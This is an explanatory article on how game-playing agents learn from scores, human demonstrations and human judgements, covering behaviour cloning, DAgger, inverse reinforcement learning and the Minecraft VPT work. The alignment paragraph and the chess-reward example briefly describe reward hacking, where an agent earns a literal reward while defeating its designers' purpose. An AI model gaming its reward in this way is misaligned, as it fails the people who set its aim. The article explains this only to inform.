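# Learning to play games from human demonstrations and from reward

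## What does an agent learn from a score, from human moves and from human judgement?

Programs have played board games since the 1950s, and games remain a favourite testing ground for artificial intelligence because the rules are fixed and a computer can play the same game millions of times. Early chess programs followed rules that people had written, but many later programs learn to play. Some learn from a score, by trying moves and keeping to those that earn points. Others copy recordings of people playing. Others estimate what people were trying to achieve, from their moves or their judgements of other play, and then pursue that aim in whatever way works best.

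### States, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that makes the moves, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and chooses an action. In chess the state is essentially the position on the board and whose turn it is; in a video game the agent often receives only the picture on the screen. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a in state s.

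After each action, the environment returns a single number called the reward. A designer can use the game's own points as the reward or write a different one. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give typical choices in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). For chess, the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. For a maze, it is often −1 for every step before the escape, which encourages the agent to escape quickly. Sutton and Barto advise against adding rewards for captured pieces in chess, since an agent might then find a way to take pieces but lose the game.

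The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole game. The total is the return, G. If the game ends after n steps, then

G = R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + … + Rₙ

where R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. This sum causes trouble when a game has no last step, because it can grow without limit, and an infinite total is useless for comparing one policy with another. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards:

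G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and later rewards count for more as γ approaches 1. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the example of a reward of 1 at every step forever, which has a discounted total of 10 when γ = 0.9.

One run of a game is an episode. It may finish in a terminal state, where the game is over, as at checkmate or the loss of the last life. Designers also stop runs at a maximum length so that an agent does not stay stuck for hours. Practitioners usually call such a run an episode too, although the thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as a segment of one, because it did not reach a terminal state. The horizon is the number of steps over which play counts. Dylan Foster and Alexander Rakhlin,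 in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), fix a horizon of H steps and define whatever comes at step H + 1 as terminal. This is convenient for proofs, but it means the episode's end is set by definition rather than by the game.

### Three sources of learning

Learning from a score is called reinforcement learning. Its objective is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, E[G], which is the average return over all possible chance outcomes. In the simplest version, the agent plays many episodes and records the average return that followed each action in each state. It then chooses the actions with better averages more often. Large games have too many states for a table of these averages, so a neural network estimates them instead. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that this approach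 still works well where designers can supply a reward and the agent can play as often as it needs. Both are harder to provide when the aim is an agent for many different games.

Copying needs no reward. It starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of people playing. In the convenient case each recording is a list of states with the action that the person took in each. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict those actions. For M recorded pairs of state and action, Santana writes the objective for games with separate, countable moves as

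choose π to maximise ln π(a₁ | s₁) + ln π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ln π(a_M | s_M)

The total is high when the policy gives high probability to what the person did. The logarithm turns a long product of probabilities into a sum, which is easier to compute and has its maximum in the same place. Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that train a policy from demonstrations. It is useful because people play with a purpose, so their recordings reach parts of a game that an agent pressing buttons at random might take very long to find. But the formula doesn't measure whether a move was good, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that an agent that copies an expert is not generally meant to outperform that expert.

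The same survey describes the remaining approach as inferring why an expert acts, rather than copying how they act. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a player's behaviour to estimate a reward that would explain it. The agent can then apply ordinary reinforcement learning to that estimated reward, and may end up playing better than the person it watched.

Moves are only one kind of evidence about an aim. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put many kinds into a single formula. They treat whatever a person does as a choice, c, from a set of options. If the person's aim is the reward r, then the probability of that choice is

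P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over all the options c′

where r(c) is the total reward that the option leads to. The number β stands for how reliably people pick the best option: at β = 0 they choose at random, and at very large β they never make a mistake. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round. The probability that r is the true aim, given the choice, is proportional to P(c | r) times the probability that r had beforehand.

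Kinds of evidence differ in the set of options a person chooses from. Someone who gives a demonstration chooses one course of play from all possible ones, while someone who watches two recordings and says which is better chooses from only two. The state in which people leave a place is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably been walking round it, and the robot should too.

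### One maze, three strategies

A small invented game shows how much the results of these methods can differ. A corridor of eight steps leads from the entrance of a maze to its exit. One coin lies on the corridor's second square. A side passage off the third square has a coin two squares in, and another off the fifth square has a coin three squares in. An empty dead end, one square deep, opens off the seventh square, just before the exit. Each coin is worth 1 point. Reaching the exit earns 5 points and ends the episode.

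In one game, a person picks up the coin in the corridor, walks past both side passages, steps into the dead end, comes back and leaves. The player takes ten steps and scores 6 points, with two coins left behind.

The score-maximiser never sees this. It explores the maze and discovers that the highest possible score is 8 points. Without discounting, it has no reason to hurry, because a full tour scores 8 whether it takes 18 steps or 180. With γ = 0.99, the quickest full tour has the highest return, 7.06, compared with 5.65 for walking straight to the exit. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the exit returns 3.29 and the full tour only 2.70, because every detour delays the 5 points at the exit. Designers often use a discount to keep the sums finite, but here it also determines whether the agent collects the coins at all.

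The copier has ten pairs of state and action to learn from. On most squares the person did one thing, and the best-fitting policy does the same every time. The person reached the seventh square twice, turning aside once and walking on the other time, so the sum of logarithms is highest when the policy gives each of these actions a probability of one half. The copier therefore sometimes leaves at once and sometimes visits the dead end, perhaps more than once. Over many runs it averages ten steps, the same number as the person took. It leaves two coins behind and has no information about what coins are worth. If it entered a side passage, it would have no recorded move to follow, and in longer games such gaps let errors build up.

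The aim-inferrer needs candidate aims. Suppose it starts with two that it considers equally likely: "points", which is the score as written, and "haste", which is −1 for every step. Suppose also that it considers eight possible routes, one for each combination of entering or skipping the side passages and the dead end, and sets β to 1. A player after points would take the observed route about 3.6% of the time, and a player in a hurry would take it about 11.7% of the time. The two skipped coins are evidence for haste, and the wrong turn is evidence against it. Together they raise the probability of haste from 50% to 76%.

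Now someone shows the player two recordings, the full 18-step tour and the straight 8-step walk, and the player prefers the short one. By the same formula, that single comparison raises the probability of haste to 96%. The agent then plans for haste and walks straight out in eight steps. It picks up the first coin only because the coin is on its path, and it skips the dead end, which served neither aim.

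| Player | What it learned from | Steps | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | – | 10 | 6 |
| Score-maximiser (γ = 0.99) | Points earned in its own attempts | 18 | 8 |
| Copier | The person's ten moves | 10 on average | 6 |
| Aim-inferrer | The same moves and one comparison | 8 | 6 |

The agent that copies moves and the agent that infers the aim behave much alike in this maze, but they would behave differently if a short cut opened from the second square to the exit. The agent that infers the aim would take the short cut, because it plans to get out quickly, while the copier would keep to the old corridor, because that is the route in the recording.

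The aim-inferrer may not have helped the player, who may have been in a hurry or may not have noticed the side passages. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed because several different rewards can make the same behaviour the best one.

The choice of method bears on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A score is an imperfect statement of an aim. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the basic mistake is to treat a reward as the "single source of truth" about what an agent should do in every situation, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what its designers wanted. An agent that takes such a reward literally may earn a lot of it while defeating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Human play can reflect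 intentions that nobody wrote down, but people also blunder, overlook things and give up. *Learning from imitation*, a chapter from CeSIA's AI safety textbook, objects that inference methods commonly assume the observed behaviour is optimal, which human play often isn't. To do better than the person, an agent needs some way to tell which moves were mistakes, and the demonstrations don't mark them.

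### Games that end in victory, in defeat or not at all

The maze has an exit, so it is clear when a run is over. Games differ a good deal in how clearly they end, and this affects how much an agent can learn from the ending alone.

The rules of chess and Go define which final positions are wins, so the reward is easy to design. A reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given at the end of the game, captures nearly everything a competitive player cares about. The difficulty is that it arrives only after perhaps a hundred moves that all earned 0.

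In classic endless Tetris, pieces fall faster and faster until the pile reaches the top and the player loses. Every episode ends in defeat, so the final state does not show whether the player played well. Performance is measured instead by how long the player lasted or how many points they scored. In Sutton and Barto's example of balancing a pole on a moving cart, every episode that ends also ends in failure. With a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up, the return is the number of steps until it falls. When a game ends only in failure, the ending indicates part of the aim, because an agent that merely stays alive is already playing tolerably. Shah and colleagues note that in many Atari games, even agents driven purely by curiosity, with no reward signal, tend to reach high scores.

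Minecraft has neither kind of ending. Players dig, build, farm and explore in a world made of blocks, and a player who dies in the ordinary survival mode comes back to life and carries on. Shah and colleagues chose it for their competition because people pursue so many different goals in it. Many players treat the defeat of a monster called the Ender Dragon as a finish. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four of Google DeepMind's AI agents that goal and no other. The agents wrote 2,783 short programs to control their characters, died 605 times, and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. This counted as a victory because their instructions named the dragon's defeat as "the only criterion". The game logged an achievement and kept running, and the session went on for another day.

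## How does an agent copy human play, and why do its mistakes build up?

Behaviour cloning in a modern video game works the same way as the copier in the maze, but with hundreds of millions of recorded moves instead of ten. It also has the same weakness, because sooner or later the agent reaches a situation for which it has no recorded move. A policy can predict the human moves in recordings very accurately and still play badly when it makes the moves itself.

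### From recordings to a policy

The first step is to build a dataset. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, collected more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players in various 3D games. They stored the picture on the screen and the player's keyboard and mouse actions twenty times a second. Each picture and its actions form one training example.

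The second step is to train a neural network on these pairs. The network takes in the picture, often with some earlier ones, and returns a probability for every possible action. The cross-entropy loss compares these probabilities with what the person did. For one pair it is

loss = −ln π(a | s)

This loss is one term of the behaviour cloning formula given earlier, with its sign reversed so that lower is better. If the network gives the person's action a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. The training program averages the loss over a batch of examples, adjusts every weight in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the average, then repeats with the next batch. Developers keep some recordings out of training and measure the loss on those too, to check that the network has not just memorised the rest.

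The third step is to play. The network receives the current picture and returns its probabilities, and the program draws one action at random in proportion to them. Separate probabilities are useful when people do different things in the same situation. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) gives the example of an expert who avoids a tree by swerving left half the time and right half the time. A policy that outputs a single steering angle may average the two and drive straight into the tree, while one that gives left and right a probability of one half each will pick a side. Mouse movement is continuous, so Yue and colleagues divide it into ranges, have the network predict a range, and draw a value within it.

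The loss treats every example alike, although some moments in a game matter far more than others. Yue and colleagues tested their model in a maze from the shooter *Quake*, where the player must press three red buttons to unlock a door. Without a written hint, the model consistently failed to press all three. Missing a button keeps the door locked, but it adds very little to the loss because the model differs from the human recording for only a moment.

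### How one mistake leads to another

The policy learns from situations that the human's actions led to, but during play its own actions determine what comes next. Suppose an agent copying a racing driver takes a bend slightly too wide. The car is now closer to the edge of the track than the driver ever went, so the recordings contain no example of how to steer from there. The agent's next action is more likely to be wrong, and it may take the car even closer to the edge.

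Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a game of T decisions in which each decision can cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the policy's average error rate, the share of decisions on which it differs from the human, in situations that the human reached. Over a whole game, that makes Tε errors on average, so the chance that the policy leaves the human's path at any point is at most Tε. Once it has left, the worst case is that every remaining decision costs 1, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the two gives

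expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the human + T²ε

At twenty decisions a second, a 50-second game has 1,000 decisions. If an agent has an error rate of 0.1% and errors are equally likely at every decision, its chance of a flawless game is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The bound on its extra cost is 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000, which is the most anyone can lose in this game. With the same error rate, the bound for a game of 100 decisions is only 10.

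The actual cost depends on where the errors fall. If they are spread evenly and the agent never recovers from one, the expected cost is about 368. But a policy that always gets the first decision wrong and would copy the other 999 perfectly also has an average error rate of 0.1%. It leaves the human's path immediately, and its cost can reach 1,000. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems a policy does this badly.

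The bound is much smaller if mistakes are easy to repair. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert can recover immediately, u is 1, and the bound for the same game falls from 1,000 to 1. If recovery takes ten costly decisions, the bound is about 10.

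However, ε now means the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, and a low error rate on human recordings doesn't guarantee a low ε. The game must also allow recovery from mistakes. If a single blunder can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

### Correcting the agent where it goes wrong

One solution is to have the human show what to do in the situations that the agent gets itself into. Ross and colleagues call their version DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

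1. Record the expert playing and train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let the policy play, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation. The expert can also share control in the early rounds, when the policy is still poor. In Santana's account, a random draw at each step decides whether the game receives the expert's action or the learner's.

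Ross and colleagues tried this in *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game similar to *Mario Kart*. A human expert supplied the correct steering for each picture, while the kart moved at a fixed speed. The track floated in space, so a kart that strayed too far fell off. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. The ordinary copier did not improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were very similar and contained little about recovering from mistakes. The DAgger kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. SMILe is an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell that mixes policies from successive rounds, and its kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

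In *Super Mario Bros.*, the same researchers measured how far Mario got through randomly generated stages, which averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The ordinary copier often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data never showed how to get over one from right beside it. With DAgger, the policy reached those positions in its own play, received the correct action for them, and learned to get free. It travelled an average of 2,980 units when the expert controlled only the first round. The average rose to 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round, possibly because the expert sometimes freed Mario, so the data covered a wider range of situations.

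These results are good evidence that extra data helps more when it comes from the learner's own mistakes. But the DAgger policy covered only about 70% of an average Mario stage, on a difficulty setting that Ross and colleagues describe as fairly easy for an average human. The Mario expert was also a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it could label thousands of situations automatically. A human doing the same job would get tired and would have to work out which buttons they would have pressed in a game they were not controlling.

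Yue and colleagues use a less demanding form of correction. An annotator watches the model play, takes over when it gets stuck or behaves strangely, guides it back to a sensible position, then returns control. Training uses only the human's actions from these sessions. The corrections make up less than 1% of the annotated data.

### Does cost really grow with the square of the horizon?

For years, researchers took the squared bound as a reason not to rely on recordings alone. Swamy wrote in 2021 that access to a simulator or to an expert who can answer questions was both necessary and sufficient for learning policies that perform well. (With a simulator, the agent can compare whole runs of its own play with the expert's, as adversarial imitation does.)

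In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra challenged this view. In the squared bound, the error rate ε is fixed, but longer games also provide more training data, because each recorded decision is an example. If the agent uses a single policy throughout the game, every example helps to train that policy, so the error rate per decision can fall as the game gets longer.

Suppose that there are K candidate policies, that one of them is exactly the expert's, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the agent trains on N recorded games with the cross-entropy loss, then, up to a constant,

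chance of leaving the expert's path during a game ≤ ln K ÷ N

The length of the game, T, doesn't appear in this formula. If the only reward is 1 point for winning, the expected loss doesn't depend on T either. If the agent can lose up to 1 point at every decision, the expected loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². When experts vary their play, the error shrinks more slowly as the number of recordings grows. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct for any given ε.

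The 2024 result depends on the learner being able to represent the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that perfect imitation is often impossible in practice, because the expert and the learner have different information or actions available. The Mario experiment is probably an example. The planner could simulate the exact consequences of future actions, while the learner used four simple linear classifiers, one per button, and received only features of the game picture. More recordings would not have closed that gap, so the fact that ordinary copying stopped improving in that experiment does not contradict the 2024 result.

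The type of action also affects how errors build up. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding errors appear more benign when states and actions are discrete, but the 2024 analysis is ill-suited to continuous control. An agent can copy a button press exactly, but it will almost never copy a steering angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that naturally settles down after a disturbance, because of feedback between the system and a slightly wrong policy. The same paper finds that expert data covering a wide range of situations avoids this problem, and gives preliminary evidence that more complex policies may also avoid it.

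So for games played with buttons, ordinary behaviour cloning has better prospects than the squared bound suggests, as long as there are many recordings and the network can reproduce what the players did.

### Copying the wrong cue

An agent that copies people can also learn to predict the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from pictures showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network trained on the same pictures with the dashboard hidden drives well.

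In games, the misleading cue is often the player's previous action. If a player holds down a key for one second in a game recorded at 20 frames a second, 19 of the 20 frames have the same action as the frame before. A policy that always repeated its last action would be right 95% of the time without using the screen image, but it would never change actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

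De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in three Atari games by printing a number for the previous action in a corner of the screen. In *Pong*, the policy trained with the number predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the policy trained without it, but earned less reward when it played. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues with simulated driving in *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which a policy that received the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that didn't, but averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The results varied widely between runs, though the policy without the recent path also did better on distance driven and interventions needed. Low loss on unseen human recordings is therefore weak evidence that a policy will play well.

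To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with many different subsets of its inputs. They then had it play with various subsets and used the game scores to work out which inputs to keep. In *Pong* and *UpNDown*, this restored the performance lost to the printed number. The method needs the game's score, so the agent no longer learns from demonstrations alone. Asking the expert instead worked on two simpler control tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, but it didn't help on the Atari games.

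Hiding past actions also has a drawback. Yue and colleagues found that their model played more like a human when it received its earlier actions, because it learned to hold an action for several frames before switching. They used more data and larger networks instead. They first built a toy braking problem with an obstacle signal, a brake light and random noise. Deeper networks learned faster to brake for the obstacle and ignore the light. A purely linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule would have solved the problem.

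They then tested game-playing models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They replaced some of the pictures with pictures from other scenes in the same game, kept the record of past actions the same, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If a model only repeats past actions, its predictions should barely change. The change generally grew with model size and the amount of data, except when data was very scarce.

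This is encouraging, but the test measures only whether a model uses the picture, and a model could still be relying on the wrong part of it. The scores also kept rising after the models had begun to overfit, so they don't reliably show how well a model will do on new recordings. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case from robotics that more data cannot fix. A small network learns to correct a robot's existing policy by predicting the difference between a human operator's action and the action the policy proposed. The network also receives the proposed action as an input, so copying that input always gives part of the answer exactly. The paper calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

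### When an opponent chooses the situation

In a single-player game, an agent that copied an expert perfectly would do as well as the expert. In a game with opponents, this isn't guaranteed, because an opponent can steer play into situations the recordings don't cover.

Two chess masters who both know how to refute a risky opening may never play it against each other, so the refutation won't appear in the records of their games. An agent could reproduce every move in those records and still lose to the first opponent who tries the opening, because it never learned the refutation.

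Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) formalize this in *Matching Multiple Experts*. They assume that the experts are in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. They measure how exploitable the copied policies are by the Nash gap, the most that any one player could gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. The gap is zero at an exact equilibrium.

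Copied policies can provably have a very large Nash gap even when they match the experts exactly, with every situation and every action occurring as often as in the experts' play. In the worst case, the gap grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount. This is roughly the number of steps that count, or 100 for γ = 0.99. No gap can grow faster than that, so a perfect match on the recordings guarantees almost nothing about how the policies fare against an opponent who departs from the recorded play.

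The guarantee holds again, with a Nash gap of zero, if the experts' play visits every possible situation and the copy matches their actions in all of them. Matching only how often each situation occurs is not enough, because different actions can lead to the same situations with very different rewards. Full coverage seems unrealistic in a game like chess, where human games reach only a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

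Bergerault and colleagues also identify a kind of game in which small copying errors do limited damage. A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the other players do. If every expert plays one, the Nash gap is at most

2nε ÷ (1 − γ)²

where n is the number of players. Here ε is the total difference between the copied and the expert action probabilities, averaged over the situations the experts reach, for the player copied least accurately. With two players, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the gap is at most 40, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 200. Reducing the error to 0.0001 brings it down to 4. But many competitive games have no dominant strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the best choice depends entirely on what the opponent does. For such games Bergerault and colleagues give a more general bound, which stays small if a slight change in the other players' behaviour only slightly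 changes a player's best reply.

Another solution is to ask the experts more questions. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows that the success of behaviour cloning with several players depends on how well the recordings cover the situations that a deviating player could reach, and that this dependence is unavoidable in general. The paper's algorithms query the expert, much as DAgger does, and reach an approximate Nash equilibrium with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They need experts who are available to answer, so an agent that has only an archive of finished games can't use them.

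## How far has copying human play gone in video games?

Video sites hold far more human play than any research team could record. A search for Minecraft videos alone turned up about 270,000 hours. Behaviour cloning can't use most of this material directly, because a video shows the screen but not which buttons the player pressed. In 2022 a team at OpenAI found a way round this problem for Minecraft. More recent projects have each trained a single agent on recordings from hundreds of games.

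### Guessing the buttons behind a video

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, first paid people to play Minecraft while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts which action the player took at each moment in a video. This is easier than choosing what to do next, because the network's input includes frames from after the action as well as before it. If a menu opens in the next frame, the player has probably just pressed the menu key. A policy receives only past frames, so predicting the player's action also requires inferring what the player wanted to do.

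On recordings kept out of training, the inverse dynamics model predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. It needed roughly a hundredth as much data as a behaviour cloning model trained on the same recordings.

The team then cut the 270,000 hours of video to about 70,000. They removed footage that had a logo or the player's face over the picture, came from consoles or phones, or showed any game mode other than survival, in which players start with nothing. The inverse dynamics model labelled every remaining frame with an action. The team then trained a policy with half a billion parameters on the labelled video by ordinary behaviour cloning, which took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

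The labelling was cheap. In a smaller test, cloned policies improved as the inverse dynamics model's training data grew to 100 hours, but hardly improved beyond that. Baker and colleagues estimated that the recordings they needed cost about $2,000, while recording 70,000 hours of play directly would have cost millions.

The cloned policy used the keyboard and mouse as a person would, taking 20 actions a second. It chopped down trees, swam, hunted animals and took items from village chests. It occasionally made a crafting table, the workbench that players need for most tools, but it averaged only 0.19 an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

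After extra training on a narrower set of recordings, in which players had ten minutes to build a simple house, the policy made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and began to make wooden and stone tools. The team also trained the general policy on online videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1", which show the opening of a game. The resulting "early-game" policy made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the general one but learned no new skills.

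### Adding a reward for a diamond pickaxe

Copying alone never took the agent beyond stone tools. Baker and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, with the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of arriving in a new world. The player has to turn logs into planks and a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, and use better tools to mine iron ore. The player then smelts the ore in a furnace to make the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds. Proficient players usually take more than 20 minutes to finish.

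The team used a shaped reward, which is given for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself, because the agent would almost never have received a reward given only for the diamond pickaxe. Each item in the sequence earned the agent a reward, with smaller rewards for items it needed in bulk and larger ones for those near the end. The agent played about 1.3 million episodes, or roughly 22 years of Minecraft at normal speed.

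Reinforcement learning can also destroy what an agent has learned from people. The cloned policy had watched players smelt iron, but smelting earns nothing until the agent has some ore. While the agent is still learning to chop wood reliably, thousands of small changes to the network can erase the later skill. Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the cloned policy, based on a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In one common form it is

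D = the sum over all actions a of p(a) × ln(p(a) ÷ q(a))

where p(a) is the probability that the cloned policy gives to an action and q(a) is the probability that the new policy gives to it. If the two policies agree, D is zero. Suppose that the cloned policy would use the furnace 10% of the time and do something else 90% of the time. If the new policy uses it 5% of the time, D is only 0.02, but if the new policy uses it 0.1% of the time, D rises to 0.37. The penalty therefore allows habits to shift but makes it costly to drop one altogether. In a run without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

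The best agent went much further. The table compares it with human players who had the same goal.

| Item | Agent's episodes | Human players' episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

An agent that started with a random policy earned almost nothing from the same reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, which is normally the first step. To get one log, a player facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 consecutive actions. An agent that pressed it at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

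Pretraining on 70,000 hours of video wasn't enough on its own either. When reinforcement learning started from the general cloned policy, the agent learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never to smelt the ore, and its reward levelled off near 13. The agent in the table started from the early-game policy and reached 25. Baker and colleagues think the general policy was too unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had everything it needed. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent sometimes shows. If the agent smelts iron in only one episode in a billion, a million episodes will probably contain no examples to reward.

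The policy trained on house-building was much better at crafting than the early-game policy, but in preliminary tests it was a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that the houses were mostly wood, sand and dirt, so the recordings contained little that would help with iron. When an agent learns from demonstrations before it learns from reward, its initial skill seems to matter less than whether it sometimes does the things that will later be rewarded.

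### From one game to hundreds

VPT played a single game, and its best results depended on a reward. Projects since 2025 have mostly tried to cover many games by copying human play alone.

*Pixels to Play* (2025), an earlier project from the group behind Yue, Salia and colleagues' study of causal confusion, covers simple 3D games. *Game-TARS* (2025) comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the chip maker NVIDIA and several universities. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026), the newest of the four, comes from a team led by Weihao Tan at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

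| Agent | Recorded play | Reward in training | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels to Play | Labelled recordings and public videos | None | Developers' observations of its play in simple games |
| Game-TARS | Over 20,000 hours | Possibly in one late stage, for reasoning | Success rates on set tasks |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours, over 1,000 games | None | Human judges, 30 short tasks in 10 games |
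| Lumine 2 | Over 10,000 hours, 134 games | None mentioned in the abstract | Finishing the main story, or hours of progress |

The late training stage of Game-TARS uses rejection fine-tuning, in which a model typically produces several attempts and trains only on those that pass a check. This stage was meant to make the model reason only when reasoning is useful. Game-TARS therefore learns mostly, but perhaps not purely, by imitation. The Lumine 2 abstract credits training on recorded gameplay but does not specify whether rewards were also used. If they were, its results would be weaker evidence of what copying alone can achieve.

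Each project needed records of which buttons players pressed. Pixels to Play combined recordings from paid players with public videos labelled by an inverse dynamics model, much as VPT did. Magne and colleagues used videos from players, especially those who race to finish games quickly, whose software draws a controller in the corner of the screen and lights up each button as they press it. One program finds the controller by comparing the picture with about 300 templates, and a neural network then reads the buttons with 96% accuracy per frame, though its joystick readings are less exact. The team blanked out the controller before training the policy, which could otherwise have relied on the displayed buttons, much as the driving policy in the previous section relied on the brake light.

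The ByteDance team hired people to play and asked them to describe their thoughts aloud at least three times a minute. Speech recognition turned the commentary into text, so that the model could learn to write a short thought before an important action. But the logged actions lagged slightly behind the pictures, so the recordings showed an action's effect before the model had to predict the action. Training on them might have produced an inverse dynamics model, which is good at labelling videos but useless for playing, because during play the effect hasn't happened yet. The team fixed the timing by tracking the mouse cursor on the screen and matching its movements to the log.

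All these recordings contain long stretches in which the player does nothing or holds down the same key. In the Game-TARS data, over 90% of actions repeat the previous one, which encourages the copycat behaviour described earlier. Magne and colleagues found that their model chose to do nothing too often, so they kept only segments in which the player was pressing something at least half the time. This cut 71,000 hours of video to about 40,000. *Game-TARS* keeps idle moments, because waiting is sometimes the right move, but gives each repeated action half the loss weight of the one before it. If a player holds a key for 20 steps, the first press normally accounts for 5% of the loss weight. With halving, the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to about 2, so the first press accounts for about half.

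### Does the skill carry over to a new game?

An AI doesn't seem to learn general skills from one game alone, even a very varied one. Kaneko (2026) reports a study in which an AI that learned from 1,600 hours of Minecraft did not get better at other games (*なんでもやれる『マインクラフト』を1600時間分学んだAIは、「別のゲームも上手くなるのか」研究。上手くならない*).

NitroGen gives the clearest measurement of how much training on many games helps with a new one. Magne and colleagues trained the model on every game except one, then continued training it on a limited amount of play from the missing game. For comparison, they trained an identical network from scratch on the same recordings of that game, with the same amount of computing. They did this for a 3D action role-playing game and for a top-down game with randomly generated levels.

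The pretrained model completed more tasks in both games, by an average of 25% in the first and 10% in the second. The widely quoted figure of 52% is for combat in the role-playing game, with both networks trained on 30 hours of recordings. It is a relative gain, so a rise from 40% of tasks to 61% would count as 52%. Navigation improved by 25%, but tasks built on the game's own mechanics improved by only 5%. Combat and navigation are similar in many games, which probably explains why those skills carried over and the others hardly did.

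Without extra training on particular games, NitroGen also completed a fair share of its 30 test tasks. It did about as well in randomly generated levels as in fixed ones it might have memorised. However, the team gave it only five attempts at each task, so one success or failure changes a task's score by 20 percentage points. The games also paused while the model computed its next actions, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would play in real time.

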